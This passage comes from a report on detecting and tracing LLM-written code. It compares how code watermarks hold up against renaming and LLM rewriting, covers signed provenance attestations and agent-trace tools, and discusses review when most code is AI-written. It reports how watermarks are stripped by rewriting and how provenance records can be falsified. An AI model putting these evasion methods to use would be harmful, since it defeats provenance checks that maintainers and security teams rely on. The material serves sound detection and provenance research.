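Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disappearing Ink*, ran a harsher test on the watermarks SWEET, WLLM and Google's SynthID. They applied automatic behaviour-preserving transformations to Python and JavaScript programs from two LLMs. Of 1,280 results, all but nine had an AUC between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. These watermarks use the preceding few tokens to choose each green list, so the detector needs short runs of tokens to survive unchanged. Once the transformations break enough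 of these runs, the detector flags watermarked code about as often as other code. However, the transformed programs can be very hard to read, and a maintainer would probably reject many of them on sight.

Newer watermarks are often added by rewriting finished code. Choi and colleagues' method chooses between equivalent forms, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, and between naming styles, such as `num_val` and `NumVal`. These choices encode a 24-bit number that identifies the model. Where there is room, several places in the program encode the same bit, and the detector takes a majority vote. After eight variables were renamed, the detector recovered the number from 97.6% of files averaging 94 lines, but from only 1.6% of files averaging 42 lines, which had less room for error correction.

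*MATRIX* (2026) describes another watermark that uses both names and structure. *SynMark* (2026) reports the percentage of a hidden message's bits that can be read correctly after editing; guessing would get 50% right. In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their watermark against LLMs that tried to remove it.

| Watermark | Edit | Result after the edit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
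| SWEET | Random renaming | 21% of programs detected | *MATRIX* |
| MATRIX | Random renaming | 96–99% detected | *MATRIX* |
| MATRIX | Rewriting by GPT-4o | 51–54% detected | *MATRIX* |
| SynMark | All identifiers renamed | 82–84% of bits correct | *SynMark* |
| Multi-channel | Rewriting by GPT-4.1 | 0% identified | Choi and colleagues |
| Multi-channel | Rewriting by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33% identified | Choi and colleagues |
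| RoCoMark | Rewriting by five LLMs | Average AUC 0.742 | *RoCoMark* |

The designers tested their own watermarks, and SWEET's 21% partly reflects poor detection before any edits, since it missed more than 60% of unedited programs in the same study. Still, the newer watermarks survive renaming fairly well, but survive much less well when an LLM rewrites the whole program. The effect also depends on which LLM does the rewriting. GPT-3.5 Turbo left many names and structures unchanged, which let some watermarks survive. In *SWaRL* (2026), rewriting by two small LLMs lowered SWEET's AUC by only 11% to 17%.

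Some watermarks resist edits but are hard to detect even in unedited code. Choi and colleagues retested one called STONE after correcting three errors in its published code. With false alarms limited to 1%, it detected 42.8% of unedited programs and 39.5% of programs after eight renames.

A strong watermark match is good evidence that a particular model produced the code, provided nobody has leaked the key or learned to imitate the watermark. A failed match is little help in identifying the code's source, because the code could come from a person, from a model without a watermark, or from a watermarked model whose output someone has rewritten.

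### Signed attestations

An attestation is a digitally signed statement about how somebody produced a file. To create one, a program computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and signs the digest and the statement with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that neither the file nor the statement has changed since.

Software companies already use attestations for builds, the process that turns source code into a finished program. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes two of the main systems. SLSA specifies what a build record should contain, including who built the program, the instructions they followed and the components they used. Sigstore ties signatures to a developer's online identity and records them in a public log. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) points out that these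 systems establish who carried out a build or release step but don't track the detailed history of AI-assisted editing. A release can therefore have a perfect build record even if nobody knows who wrote its source code.

Newer tools try to record where code came from as it is written. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard, defines a common format for recording which code came from AI, which model wrote it and in which conversation. The open-source tool agentdiff connects to agents such as Claude Code and Codex and saves a signed record with each commit, listing the agent, the model and the exact lines. These records give far more detail than classifiers can, because classifiers do badly on single lines.

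A statement with a valid signature can still be false. A contributor can switch the recorder off, or paste code from a chatbot in a browser and let the recorder log it as human work. After later edits, the statement describes code that no longer exists. *Assay* (2026) proposes signed claims that lapse when the code they depend on changes. Someone then has to check the new version, but the lapsed claim shows that a check is needed.

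| Evidence | What it needs | Who must cooperate | What happens after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The code, and tests on similar code | Nobody | The verdict can reverse without warning |
| Commit record | Intact project history | The toolmaker and everyone who commits or merges | Changing the code leaves the record alone, but a squash merge can erase it |
| Watermark | The key, enough code and sometimes the LLM | The LLM's provider, or whoever marks the finished code | The signal weakens, and a full rewrite can remove it |
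| Signed attestation | A recording tool and trusted keys | The toolmaker, the contributor and the project | The signature no longer matches the new code |

Only a classifier works without anyone's cooperation, which is why people still use one on old code or code from strangers.

### When most new code involves an LLM

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). When LLMs write that much of the code, labelling it as human or LLM does little to narrow a search. If a detector had a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 2%, a flag would raise the probability of LLM authorship from 75% to 99%, but the detector would flag about 70% of all the code. A security team that started with the flagged files would still have most of the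 code to read.

One response is to ignore the label and review all code alike, because people write vulnerable code too and the results for C show that LLM code isn't always riskier. Bodkin and colleagues argue that whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for it, however much of it AI did. They propose audits in which developers explain their work to an independent examiner without AI help. Such an audit can reveal code that nobody understands, whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

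Provenance records are most useful after something goes wrong. If a model release turns out to produce a particular vulnerability, a project with good records can find every commit that release contributed to. Khosravani and Mockus want Git commits to carry standard AI metadata, similar to the `Signed-off-by` line that many projects use to certify that a contributor may submit the code.

Records can also show whether anyone checked the work. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined 45 coding-agent sessions and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. A reviewer with limited time could start with those episodes, since reviewing everything equally can leave little attention for each change. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output had grown while human review comments per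 line had fallen.

A project can hold all its code to the same standard and still record which model helped write it, who approved it and which tests they ran. A classifier can't recover those details later, and its prediction about authorship adds very little for a maintainer who has the records.
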